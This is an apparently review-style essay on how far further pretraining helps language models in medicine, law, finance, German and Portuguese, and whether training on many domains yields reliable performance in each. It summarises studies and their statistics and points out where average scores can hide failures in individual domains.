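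On that average, three of the ten medical models were more accurate than their base models on CASI when given no examples, and none were when given three. On MIMIC-III, two were more accurate than their base models without examples, and three were with examples. Fine-tuning raised both medical and general-purpose models to high accuracy and left no consistent difference between them.

Further pretraining on medical text thus did little for the medical senses of acronyms, perhaps partly because of the type of text. Research articles usually spell out an acronym when they first use it, but doctors writing notes usually don't, and their notes also have their own jargon and many grammatical errors. Adapting a model to PubMed may therefore expose it to little of the language of clinical notes. None of these ten models had clinical notes as its main source, so the results are weaker evidence about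 adaptation to such notes.

### How earlier comparisons overstated the gains

Seven earlier papers introduced the medical language models. Three of them did not compare their model with its base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

Jeong and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted the more accurate model as the winner, however small the difference. On medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, this raised the medical models' share of wins from 9.0% to 74.2%. Without a significance test there are almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. Dropping the test could therefore account for much of the increase.

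Using the same prompt for both models also had a large effect. With the significance test still applied, giving both models Clinical-Camel's best prompts raised its win rate on medical knowledge with three examples from 0% to 54.5% and lowered its loss rate from 36.4% to 0%. Apart from the choice of examples, the two models' best prompts on one dataset differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash marks set off the word "Question".

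The stricter method, however, can miss small gains, because nine of the 13 medical knowledge datasets have only 100 to 310 test questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the confidence interval for a set of 135 extends about 7.5 points on either side of the measured difference, so a real gain of 2 or 3 points would normally count as a tie. The fine-tuning comparisons left out these nine sets, which may be one reason those comparisons showed modest gains.

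### German medicine

The medical models above were built mainly from English research articles, which are plentiful in general training data. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, adapted models to German medicine. They trained a classifier to find the medical pages in a large German web corpus, which made up about 2.2% of its words, and then trained three instruction-following models on those pages for two passes.

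Further pretraining on plain text tends to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the researchers merged each adapted model with its original version by interpolating between their parameters. The table gives average accuracy on four German multiple-choice tests. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the merged model's net reduction in errors as a share of the original model's errors.

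| Model | Original | After further pretraining | After merging | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 11% |

Before merging, the 24-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points, about the size of the standard error, while Mistral 7B gained 6.6. But the larger model had fewer errors to correct, and after merging it had reduced them by nearly as large a proportion as the smaller models had, so the benefit may not disappear in larger models.

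The large model's results were less favourable on open-ended answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the adapted Qwen model beat its original version by 66% to 33%, but the adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original. The researchers suspect that the merging method or its settings may not suit larger models. Adaptation also raised the Qwen model's win rate against the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model from 9% to 31%, though Qwen remained clearly weaker.

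Adaptation also had side effects that multiple-choice tests can't detect. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original. The Qwen model did not develop this problem, and it made fewer typing errors than before.

### Style before facts

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026), the same group adapted eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to the German medical corpus and tested each one at 18 points during training. They measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-5-mini to compare each adapted model's open-ended answers to 216 medical prompts with those of the original model.

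The researchers fitted a curve to each model's progress and calculated how many tokens it took to reach 90% of the total gain. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. Accuracy levelled off clearly enough to fit a curve in only six of the eight models, and preferences levelled off earlier than accuracy in five of those six. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but with six pairs, a two-sided test of this kind can fall below 0.05 only if all six differences are in the same direction. The study therefore had little chance of reaching significance even if the effect is real.

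Other measurements also suggest that the models picked up the style of German medical writing first and more of its facts later. The judge's scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement reached their maximum early, while its scores for factual accuracy kept rising until the end. The change in how often the model used each token, which was measured without the judge, reached 90% of its total after a median of 1.9 billion tokens.

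Better style did not usually lead to better medical answers. Doll and colleagues also tested the models on 180 German health conversations, most of them machine-translated, and scored the answers against criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models ended training with higher scores than their original versions, the same two that had the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions. A developer who stopped after 2 billion tokens because the judge's preferences had levelled off could therefore have a model that sounds like a doctor but has gained little medical knowledge.

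Gains also took more compute as model size increased. Per unit of compute, the smallest Qwen2.5 model improved its preference score about 12 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter one. After adaptation, the largest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, scored slightly below its original version on preferences. But adaptation brought Qwen2.5 7B close to the unadapted 14-billion-parameter model, raising its preference score against that model from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equality.

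### Portuguese exams and model size

A gain over the original model doesn't show that domain text was responsible, because any further training in German or Portuguese might help a model that has seen relatively little of the language. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, controlled for this by comparing specialised training with further general training. They used classifiers to extract 8.4 billion tokens each of legal, medical and accounting text from a Portuguese web corpus of 58 billion tokens. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters either on the whole corpus once or on one of the extracts seven times, using the same amount of compute in both cases.

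The tests were professional exams from 2023 and 2024, including 478 questions from the Brazilian bar exam. The score was each model's perplexity on the letter of the correct option, so lower is better. The specialised models did better than the general ones in all three domains and at every size, although the researchers had expected larger models to benefit less from specialised training because they have room for both general and specialised knowledge.

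In law, the specialised models' efficiency advantage grew with model size. The smallest general model needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach its best score as the smallest legal model needed to reach its own. For the largest models, the ratio was 4.3. These ratios don't compare the tokens needed to reach the same score. The 14-billion-parameter legal model reached its best score after 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes through the legal text, while the smallest legal model took four passes. This may be partly because larger models overfit repeated text sooner.

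In law, the gap in exam scores did not clearly grow with model size. It did seem to grow in medicine and accounting, but the corpus contained little text from those domains, so the researchers had to accept pages with very low relevance ratings. They suspect that with better data these domains would look like law. The study therefore supports the claim that larger models still benefit from specialised training, but it does not firmly show that they benefit more than smaller ones. It also tested only four model sizes, and the researchers picked each model's best checkpoint using the same exams that they report.

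The legal pages were also part of the general corpus, so the specialised models saw no document that the general models lacked. Their advantage must have come from concentrating on the legal pages and repeating them. The general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so the classifiers had not simply picked out better-written pages.

### Law, finance and one company's products

Adaptation made much less difference in a test on European Union law. In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) collected 5,253 sentences from 136 legal acts and had models identify those that oblige someone to report information to an authority. This is difficult because phrases like "shall submit" also appear in other kinds of provision. They compared Mistral 7B with Saul-7B, the same model after further pretraining on 30 billion tokens of legal text.

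After fine-tuning, Saul had an F1 score of 0.869 and Mistral 0.866. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger general-purpose model, scored 0.891, significantly higher than both. Saul's legal training helped mainly when labelled data was very scarce. With 10 training examples, Saul reached nearly half of its final score, well ahead of the general-purpose models, but beyond about 2,000 examples the models performed similarly.

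When fine-tuning changed only a few parameters, a legal version of BERT scored 0.791 and ordinary BERT scored 0.773, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). This result doesn't support the summary of the paper, which describes legal pretraining as clearly beneficial in that setting.

In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The loss on other filings fell modestly, mostly during the first 200 million tokens, while the loss on Wikipedia text hardly changed. Ponnock attributes the quick levelling off to the regular structure of the filings. The low, fixed learning rate could also have limited both the gain and the forgetting. The study didn't test the models on financial tasks, so it doesn't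 show whether the lower loss made them more useful.

The case for adaptation is clearer for knowledge specific to one company, which a general-purpose model has had little opportunity to learn. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) adapted the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to JP1, a family of business software from Hitachi. They trained it on only 18.3 million tokens of product documents, mixed with general Japanese text, and also fine-tuned it on questions and answers generated from the manuals. JP1 gives special meanings to ordinary words such as "job", so the model had to learn these meanings as well as facts.

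The test consisted of ten customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk. To find out where the models failed, Tsunokake and colleagues ran it in three versions:

1. The model answered without help, so it had to recall the relevant facts, reason from them and write the answer.
2. The model received the relevant facts from the manuals and had to do the rest.
3. The model received the conclusion as well and only had to write the answer.

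Without help, the adapted model answered correctly 39% of the time, about the same as the original model when given the relevant facts. Further training therefore improved recall about as much as giving the model exactly the right passages. The remaining failures came mainly from reasoning and partly from writing the answer. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored above 90% when given the conclusions.

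An expert also rated answers to 20 questions. The adapted model gave 10 useful answers, GPT-4o gave 8, and the original model gave 7, with or without an ordinary retrieval system. None of the answers was good enough to send to a customer unchanged. With only 20 questions, a difference of two or three useful answers is weak evidence that the adapted model is better than either of the others.

### When the model receives the documents

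If adaptation mainly helps a model recall facts, its benefit should shrink when the prompt supplies those facts. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested this in *MedMeta* with 81 medical meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier studies. They compared Gemma 27B with its medical version, MedGemma 27B, by having each model write the conclusion of every meta-analysis. Three other language models scored these conclusions from 0 to 5.

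| Information in the prompt | Gemma | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Abstracts of all the studies combined | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Five retrieved abstracts per search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten retrieved abstracts per search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

Without documents, MedGemma's lead of 0.40 was statistically significant (p = 0.004). With the abstracts of all the right studies, the lead fell to 0.14 and was just short of significance (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues conclude that supplying documents largely cancels the benefit of medical training.

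The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers did not test whether the two leads differed, and MedGemma still led by 0.31 with five retrieved abstracts per search. Human annotators rated 20 of the meta-analyses and found no significant difference between the models with or without documents, although their average ratings followed a similar pattern.

The documents had a much clearer effect. The full set of abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81 and MedGemma's by 0.54, so Gemma with documents did better than MedGemma without them. Medical training also did not protect against bad documents. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, both models wrote false conclusions and scored about 1.

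### What a null result can mean

An adapted model may fail to beat its base model because the base model had already learned the material. This explanation fits the medical results best. Jeong and colleagues cite a public ranking in which Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model, outscored Meditron-70B, a much larger medical model built on Llama 2. The less frequent gains for medical models based on Llama 3 also support it. If so, general pretraining supplied the knowledge that medical exams test, though not necessarily rarer medical facts, which the exams may never cover.

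The added text may also have duplicated the base model's training data. Nearly all the medical models were trained mainly on PubMed, and open datasets that developers commonly use for general pretraining already include PubMed articles. But the Portuguese experiment shows that repeated text can still help, so duplication explains a null result only if the model had already learned most of what that text could teach it. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would compare gains on documents inside and outside the base model's corpus and requires a model with public training data.

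Too little adaptation plausibly explains some cases. Clinical-Camel's medical material included only 20,000 PubMed articles, and the German models needed a median of 3.5 billion tokens to get most of their gain in factual accuracy. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Code Llama 7B, which trained on 500 billion tokens of code and matched the general-purpose Llama 2 70B at programming. But Saul's 30 billion tokens of legal text made almost no difference on EU law, while 18 million tokens of product documents improved recall of JP1. The amount of text evidently matters less than whether it contains what the model lacks and needs for the task.

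Forgetting can cancel a gain or turn it into a loss. It best explains many of the medical models' losses. These became much rarer when the researchers restricted the output, and on tests of medical knowledge they disappeared after fine-tuning, so the models had probably lost some ability to answer in the required form rather than their medical knowledge. Tsunokake and colleagues found a similar problem when they left the general Japanese text out of training. Their model recalled the product documents slightly better but wrote worse answers, even when it was given the right conclusion.

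Further pretraining doesn't always make a model forget what it knew. Doll and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting in their eight merged models on general tests. In the Portuguese study, the larger specialised models forgot less of their general knowledge in English than the models trained on general Portuguese text, apparently because the specialised models reached their best scores after fewer training steps. After fine-tuning, both models in each pair performed well on clinical notes, so forgetting can't easily explain why they tied. The PubMed text probably added little that was useful for those notes.

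### When adaptation is likely to help

Adaptation is most likely to help when the base model has seen little of the material and the task depends on recalling it. Text that is private or specific to one organisation almost always meets the first condition. The JP1 experiment supports this, although its main test had only ten questions. Retrieval may still be cheaper and easier to update, but a poor retrieval system can miss the passages the model needs.

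How much a domain differs from ordinary web text predicts the benefit of further pretraining less reliably for large models than it did for RoBERTa. PubMed articles and legal opinions look very different from most web pages, yet further pretraining on them often helped little, because general corpora now include so much of both. Training on the German and Portuguese text helped, even though it came from the web. The benefit depends on how well the model has already learned the domain, which the style of the documents does not show.

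Language seems to matter for the same reason. The clearest gains on medical exams were in German. Training on specialised Portuguese text beat training on general Portuguese text, so the benefit did not come from the language alone. But no study here adapted the same model to the same subject in both English and another language, so the contribution of language remains uncertain.

Model size has no consistent effect across these studies. Smaller models usually have more errors to correct and take less compute to adapt, but the Portuguese results and the merged 24-billion-parameter German model show that larger models can improve too. The 70-billion-parameter models, the largest in Jeong and colleagues' comparison, gained little from medical text that their base models had probably seen. Developers therefore can't tell from the parameter count whether adaptation will help, and have to test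 the base model on the domain first.

Adapted models also have to compete with general-purpose models other than their own base. In the *MedMeta* test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 without any documents, while MedGemma scored 2.72 with all the right abstracts. The comparison may favour Gemini somewhat, because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the test items and a related model as one of the judges. None of these studies compares an adapted model with the leading closed models of late 2026, which are much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. For a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company, the relevant comparison is with the best general-purpose model it can run on its own computers. The German results suggest that an adapted 7-billion-parameter model can come close to an unadapted one twice its size.

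## Whether training on many domains gives robust generalisation

Most developers train one model on text from many domains, rather than a separate model for each specialty, and expect it to handle whatever users ask. The null results for many adapted medical models seem to support this strategy, since the general-purpose base models often did just as well. But a broad corpus helps with some kinds of generalisation much more than others.

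### Three kinds of generalisation

A model generalises to new text when it does well on unseen documents from a domain that made up a large part of its training mix. For example, a model trained on millions of news articles usually does well on new ones. Loss on held-out text measures this ability because that text comes from the same mixture as the training documents.

Skill transfer is harder. The model has to apply something it learned in common domains to a domain that barely appeared in training. For example, it might learn from ordinary contracts how an exception limits a general rule, then use this to read marine salvage agreements, which it has rarely seen.

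A domain can also be absent from the corpus, as when it is covered only in a company's unpublished internal manuals. A model can't learn from other text which error code a machine displays when its filter is blocked, unless the code can be inferred from that text. If the manual is in the prompt, the model can still do useful work by applying reading and reasoning skills learned from other domains. Otherwise, the best response is to state that it doesn't have the information.

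These boundaries depend on how finely one divides the corpus. Any large model is trained on plenty of legal text, but the procedural rules of one small court may be nearly or completely absent from its training data.

### The argument for breadth

The best evidence for broad training is that general-purpose models now match or beat many specialised ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did better than a legal model of similar size on EU law. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that general-purpose reasoning models were competitive on medical benchmarks and more robust under adversarial conditions. Medical training still helped in that study, raising one model's overall accuracy from 44.4% to 51.6%, but a better general-purpose model can easily make up a difference of that size.

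There is also a good theoretical reason to expect training on many domains to help, since much of a model's improvement on a rare domain can come from updates on common text. A specialised model loses some of that benefit.

To conclude that broad training gives reliable performance in each domain, however, one needs something like the following premises:

1. A broad corpus covers every domain.
2. What a model learns in common domains transfers to rare ones.
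3. Adding domains costs the others little.
4. Good average performance implies good performance in each domain.

Coverage and transfer can partly substitute for each other, since a model trained on plenty of text about a subject needs little transfer from other subjects. Neither can replace the premise about averages, because the evidence that general-purpose models are reliable is usually an average score.

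### Does a broad corpus cover every domain?

Adding a new source helps with rare facts only if it documents facts that the old sources rarely cover. Kandpal and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing five corpora. They used their document counts for the TriviaQA questions to calculate the rank correlation between each pair, which is 1 if both corpora put the questions in the same order from most to least documented.

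| | The Pile | C4 | OpenWebText | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (English part) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| The Pile | | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| C4 | | | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| OpenWebText | | | | 0.91 |

The correlations are very high even though different groups built the corpora in different ways. The Pile is 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and OpenWebText is 39 gigabytes of pages that Reddit users linked to, but the facts rank in almost the same order in both. People write a lot about the same subjects wherever they write, so a new general source will tend to leave the same gaps.

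A rank correlation measures how rare facts are relative to each other, but how well a model learns a fact depends on the absolute number of documents about it. If the number of documents about every fact rose in proportion to the size of the corpus, a fact with two documents in OpenWebText would have about 42 in The Pile, and the rank correlation between the two corpora would be 1. More text of the same kind can therefore help a model learn rare facts even if those facts remain the rarest.

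The correlations also cover only facts that trivia writers chose to ask about, most of which had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in The Pile. Because this range is so wide, document counts from two corpora could correlate closely overall even if the corpora differed a good deal in which of the rarest facts they document. The correlations don't cover hospital protocols or local court rules, on which a specialised source could differ much more from the web.

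New sources clearly fill gaps in format. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models, changing only the corpus. Three corpora came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and three also included curated sources such as academic papers, books and code. On Max, a programming language for music, two of the web-only models had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409. The models trained with curated sources had no comparable spikes, and the gaps between those models stayed mostly stable through training. Filtering is a possible cause of the spikes, as it is of the missing LaTeX.

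A corpus can cover every topic and every format and still contain very few examples of particular combinations. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose training mixtures, starts from the 576 combinations of topic and format in the web corpus of Wettig and colleagues. The 288 largest combinations contain 94% of the text. The study leaves out the other 288, which share the remaining 6%, because such small categories add noise when estimating domain weights. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the resulting mixture isn't tuned for the rarest kinds of text.

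A broad corpus probably includes something on almost every public subject, but that doesn't mean the facts of each subject appear often enough for a model to learn them. The corpus also can't include unpublished text.

### Do procedures transfer better than facts?

A model that has learned to calculate a slope can do it with numbers it has never seen, but knowing where Dante was born doesn't help it name another poet's birthplace. We would therefore expect a model to draw on many documents when it carries out a procedure and on a few specific ones when it recalls a fact. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

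The researchers used influence functions to estimate, from the finished model, how much a document contributed to an answer. An exact measurement would require removing the document from the corpus and training the model again. The method compares the gradient for the document with the gradient for the answer, adjusting for how the loss curves around the model's parameters. The researchers applied it to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, using a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple linear equations.

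A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence other slope calculations in a similar way, and the same was mostly true within the other mathematical tasks. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The answer to a factual question appeared among its 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some answers appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's.

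The findings of Ruis and colleagues are good evidence that models learn general procedures and don't just look up worked answers. But the transfer they found is narrower than the argument for training on many domains depends on, because a document's influence on one type of mathematical task mostly did not correlate with its influence on another. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, but there was little sign that they also helped with equations. The study also examined only a small sample of the training data, so it could have missed rare documents with a large influence, though Ruis and colleagues give good reasons to think this unlikely.

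*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between more distant domains. Warming up models on abstract, structured data before ordinary pretraining improved their later results in natural language, code and informal mathematics. The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters. Evidently, some useful skills can transfer from data that contains no facts about any of these domains.

### Transfer to medicine, law and finance

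Later stages of training allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model on one domain and measure the effect on others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this for reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. It first used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 openly available models with their versions from before this training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

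These averages combine very different results. One model gained 30 points in its own domain and another lost 26. Outside their training domains, 12 of the 18 models got worse and the other six improved. The models also differed in size, data and training method, so Hu and colleagues trained three more from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table shows the direction of the changes they report.

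| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge-intensive tasks, such as law and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better | Worse |
| Code | Little transfer | Better | Worse |
| Other subjects | Better | No clear change | Worse |

Training on mathematics helped with code, which also requires exact steps in a fixed notation, but training on mathematics or code didn't help with law, medicine or finance. More surprisingly, neither did training on other subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that tasks in these three fields have no common template, so training on one field helps little with another.

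Some of the losses may reflect how the models answered rather than what they knew. After training on finance, one model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Each PubMedQA answer is yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score far above either figure. The transfer result also depended on the starting model. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics raised its average accuracy in the other domains by 1.4 points, although this average includes code. The study is therefore better evidence that transfer is unreliable than that it never happens.

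*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) suggests that missing knowledge is the main obstacle to generalisation. It compares two models with 7 billion parameters that received the same medical fine-tuning. One had already been trained on another model's reasoning, mainly about mathematics and code, and it averaged 38.1% on five medical tests, while the ordinary model averaged 52.8%. After reinforcement learning on medical questions, the first model's average fell to 31.5% and the ordinary model's rose to 60.0%.

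The researchers also checked the facts in each reasoning step against medical textbooks, using GPT-4o as the judge. After fine-tuning, 56.5% of the steps from the model trained on mathematics and code agreed with the textbooks, compared with 63.4% from the ordinary model. The result shows that skill in mathematics can't make up for a shortage of medical knowledge. Reasoning practice may still be harmless in a mixture that also contains plenty of medical text, since the earlier training may have made the model forget some medicine.

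*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar division across 15 models and 13 domains. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 22.3 points in mathematics and lowered it by 12.4 in political science. Reasoning made ten of the 15 models worse in political science and nine worse in history. According to the paper, reasoning can't supply a missing fact and adds noise instead. Stronger models have more stored facts to recover, which probably explains why reasoning improved recall in the more recent studies of Wikipedia facts.

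### When the same knowledge appears in unfamiliar language

A model that has learned a fact can still fail to recall it in a kind of text where it never saw that fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests this across languages. The researchers continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had removed every mention of the entities in the test questions, so any correct answers had to come from the English training. The transfer score was 39.9%, and the paper concludes that most of the knowledge learned in English was not accessible in Persian.

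Two languages differ far more than two domains in the same language, so this is probably close to a worst case. But smaller differences also matter. Badhe and colleagues cite ReDial, a benchmark on which models often failed reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardised English. They also cite work in which models did worse on Indian-language messages typed in Latin letters than on those in the usual scripts, even when the models seemed to identify what the writer wanted. A skill that looks general on common text may therefore depend partly on the form of that text.

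Transfer to rare domains is most dependable when the task requires a familiar procedure and the prompt supplies the facts, and least dependable when the task requires facts that appear only in the domain's documents.

### What does adding a domain cost the others?

Adding a new domain to the training data can harm the old ones through displacement or interference. Displacement happens because the training budget is fixed, so the new text takes the place of old text. If a developer gives 10% of the tokens to a new domain and shrinks everything else in proportion, a domain that had 1% of the tokens now has 0.9%. Interference, or negative transfer, means that the new text makes the model worse in an old domain even if the amount of old text stays the same.

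In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) collected image–text pairs from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia and Reddit. They used these to train CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and tested how well the models handled unusual images. No source was best on every test. For example, models trained on Shutterstock images did best with sketches, while those trained on Reddit images were the most robust to objects in odd positions and settings.

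The researchers then combined image-text pairs from YFCC, which is drawn from Flickr, and LAION, which is drawn from the wider web. They measured robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on unusual images with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. After a mathematical transformation of the scores, models trained on the same source fall along a line, and a higher line means better accuracy on the unusual images at the same ImageNet accuracy. A mixture of 7.5 million pairs from each source gave a line between those for 15 million pairs from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly between those two.

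In that comparison, the mixture contained only half as much of each source. But the result was the same when Nguyen and colleagues used all 30 million pairs, so the smaller amount of data from each source can't explain it.

They also proved that this happens in a simplified model that sorts examples into two classes. Each dataset i has a vector θ_i that points in the direction separating the classes. If a mixture contains n₁ examples from one dataset and n₂ from another, the trained model points on average in the direction

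θ_mix = (n₁ · θ₁ + n₂ · θ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The model has only one direction to use for everything, so θ_mix is a compromise that lies between θ₁ and θ₂. The slope of the line depends on how close θ_mix is to the best direction for each of the two tests, so it lies between the slopes for θ₁ and θ₂.

A large language model is much less constrained, since it can use context to recognise a domain and treat it differently. The CLIP models were also small, and the mixture's intermediate line doesn't mean it was less accurate on unusual images, because extra data can raise accuracy on both tests by moving a model further up a less favourable line. The study is therefore a good reason not to assume that a mixture combines the strengths of its sources, but weak evidence that mixing text domains does much damage.

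### Evidence from mixing text

The early controlled tests suggest that the effect of training on text from other domains depends on when it happens. Training a finished model on an irrelevant domain often made it worse at its task, but starting a biomedical model on general text barely lowered its performance on the larger tests.

The mixing ratio matters a lot in practice because domains can help or harm one another and training budgets are limited. *Olmix* (2026) presents a method for updating the ratios as developers add, remove and revise datasets. Over five such updates, the method improved results on other tasks by 11.6% over training without mixing. It did as well as recalculating the whole mixture each time, with 74% less compute.

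The best mixture for one purpose is usually narrow. *LinMix* estimates how much each domain helps with a chosen target, such as a set of science questions. In the limiting case of its formula, the optimal mixture takes as much text as the preset caps allow from the most helpful domain, then from the next most helpful, until the budget runs out. A mixture that serves every domain must therefore compromise on most of them, though perhaps only slightly.

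The harm from mixing domains is also hard to predict. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that domains sometimes cooperate and sometimes conflict, and that a domain's importance changes with the amount of training data. The mixture that works best in a small trial run can therefore be wrong for a full-sized model. Model size has a similar effect, because a domain's facts may be worth storing only above a certain capacity.

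The premise that a model can train on many domains with little loss of performance in each is most plausible for large models with long training runs, which have room for many domains and enough tokens for each. The loss can be large for a small model, or for a domain that makes up a tiny share of the training data.

### What an average can hide

The usual training loss is a weighted average, Σ_d w_d · L_d. A developer who wanted reliable performance everywhere would care more about the worst domain:

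L_worst = max_d L_d

where the maximum runs over all the domains. The average puts almost no limit on this quantity. Losses can't be negative, so all that follows from an average loss L is that L_d ≤ L / w_d. If the average is 2 nats and a domain has 1% of the tokens, its loss could in principle be 200.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If a model's average accuracy is a and a domain supplies a fraction w of the test questions, the lowest possible accuracy in that domain is 1 − (1 − a) / w, or zero if that is negative. The table gives this minimum for a model that answers 97% of all questions correctly.

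| Domain's share of the test | Lowest possible accuracy in the domain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 3% or less | 0% |

Real errors are rarely so concentrated, but only separate results for each domain can rule out such concentration. Badhe and colleagues similarly criticise current evaluation practice, saying that improvements in the average hide failures on rare knowledge.

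The averaging method also matters. Magnusson and colleagues' equal-weight average, called a macro average, is a mean of perplexities, whereas ordinary perplexity averages the losses first. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers, one of seven domains in a collection. If its perplexity on each of the other six had been 14, the macro average would have been about 55,900 and ordinary perplexity only about 60. A very bad domain therefore stands out in the macro average but is partly hidden in ordinary perplexity, even with equal amounts of text from each domain.

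Good perplexity in a domain still doesn't guarantee good answers. When the researchers ranked their six models by perplexity on each source and by accuracy on eight question sets, some rankings agreed and others were nearly reversed. Six models are too few to establish which sources predict which tasks, but the result is a reason to test models on the task itself.

### Training for the worst domain

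A developer can also change what training optimises. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) describes DoReMi, a method from 2023 that works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model and record its loss in each domain.
2. Train a small proxy model and calculate its excess loss in each domain, which is its own loss minus the reference model's.
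3. During this training, give more weight to domains with a high excess loss.
4. Use the resulting weights to choose the data for a much larger model.

Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is inherently hard to predict. A method that used only raw loss could devote most of the training to random serial numbers, which no model can learn to predict, and too little to medical text, on which the model could still improve.

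This approach protects only the domains on the developer's list. If "medicine" is a single entry, a model can have a low loss on medicine and still do badly on rare diseases. Dividing the list more finely helps until the categories become too small to measure reliably, which is why *LinMix* dropped its smallest ones. The large model still trains on an ordinary weighted average, so the method changes only the weights and doesn't guarantee a good result in the worst domain.

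### Consistency on easy questions

Averages can hide unreliability even on questions that require no specialist knowledge. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) tested this with 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details, such as names or layout, but require the same skill.

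The researchers gave each prompt to each model six times. From the results they calculated the probability that one attempt would be right, that four attempts at the same prompt would all be right, and that four attempts at every prompt in a family would all be right. The last and strictest measure requires 16 correct answers. The table gives the results for the five models that did best on it.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts in a family |
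|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on all 16. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since even rare errors add up over that many attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Its actual score was much higher because nearly all its errors fell on a few prompts that it failed repeatedly.

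The models could usually do the task in some form. All five got at least one answer right in every family, and failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its variants. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on just one of the four prompts. Models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes.

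### What the exam implies for rare domains

*Humanity's First Exam* is strong evidence against inferring reliability from one average score. But Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people can answer with common sense or perception, so it doesn't test rare domains. How well a model counts mugs doesn't establish whether it knows the side effects of a rarely prescribed drug.

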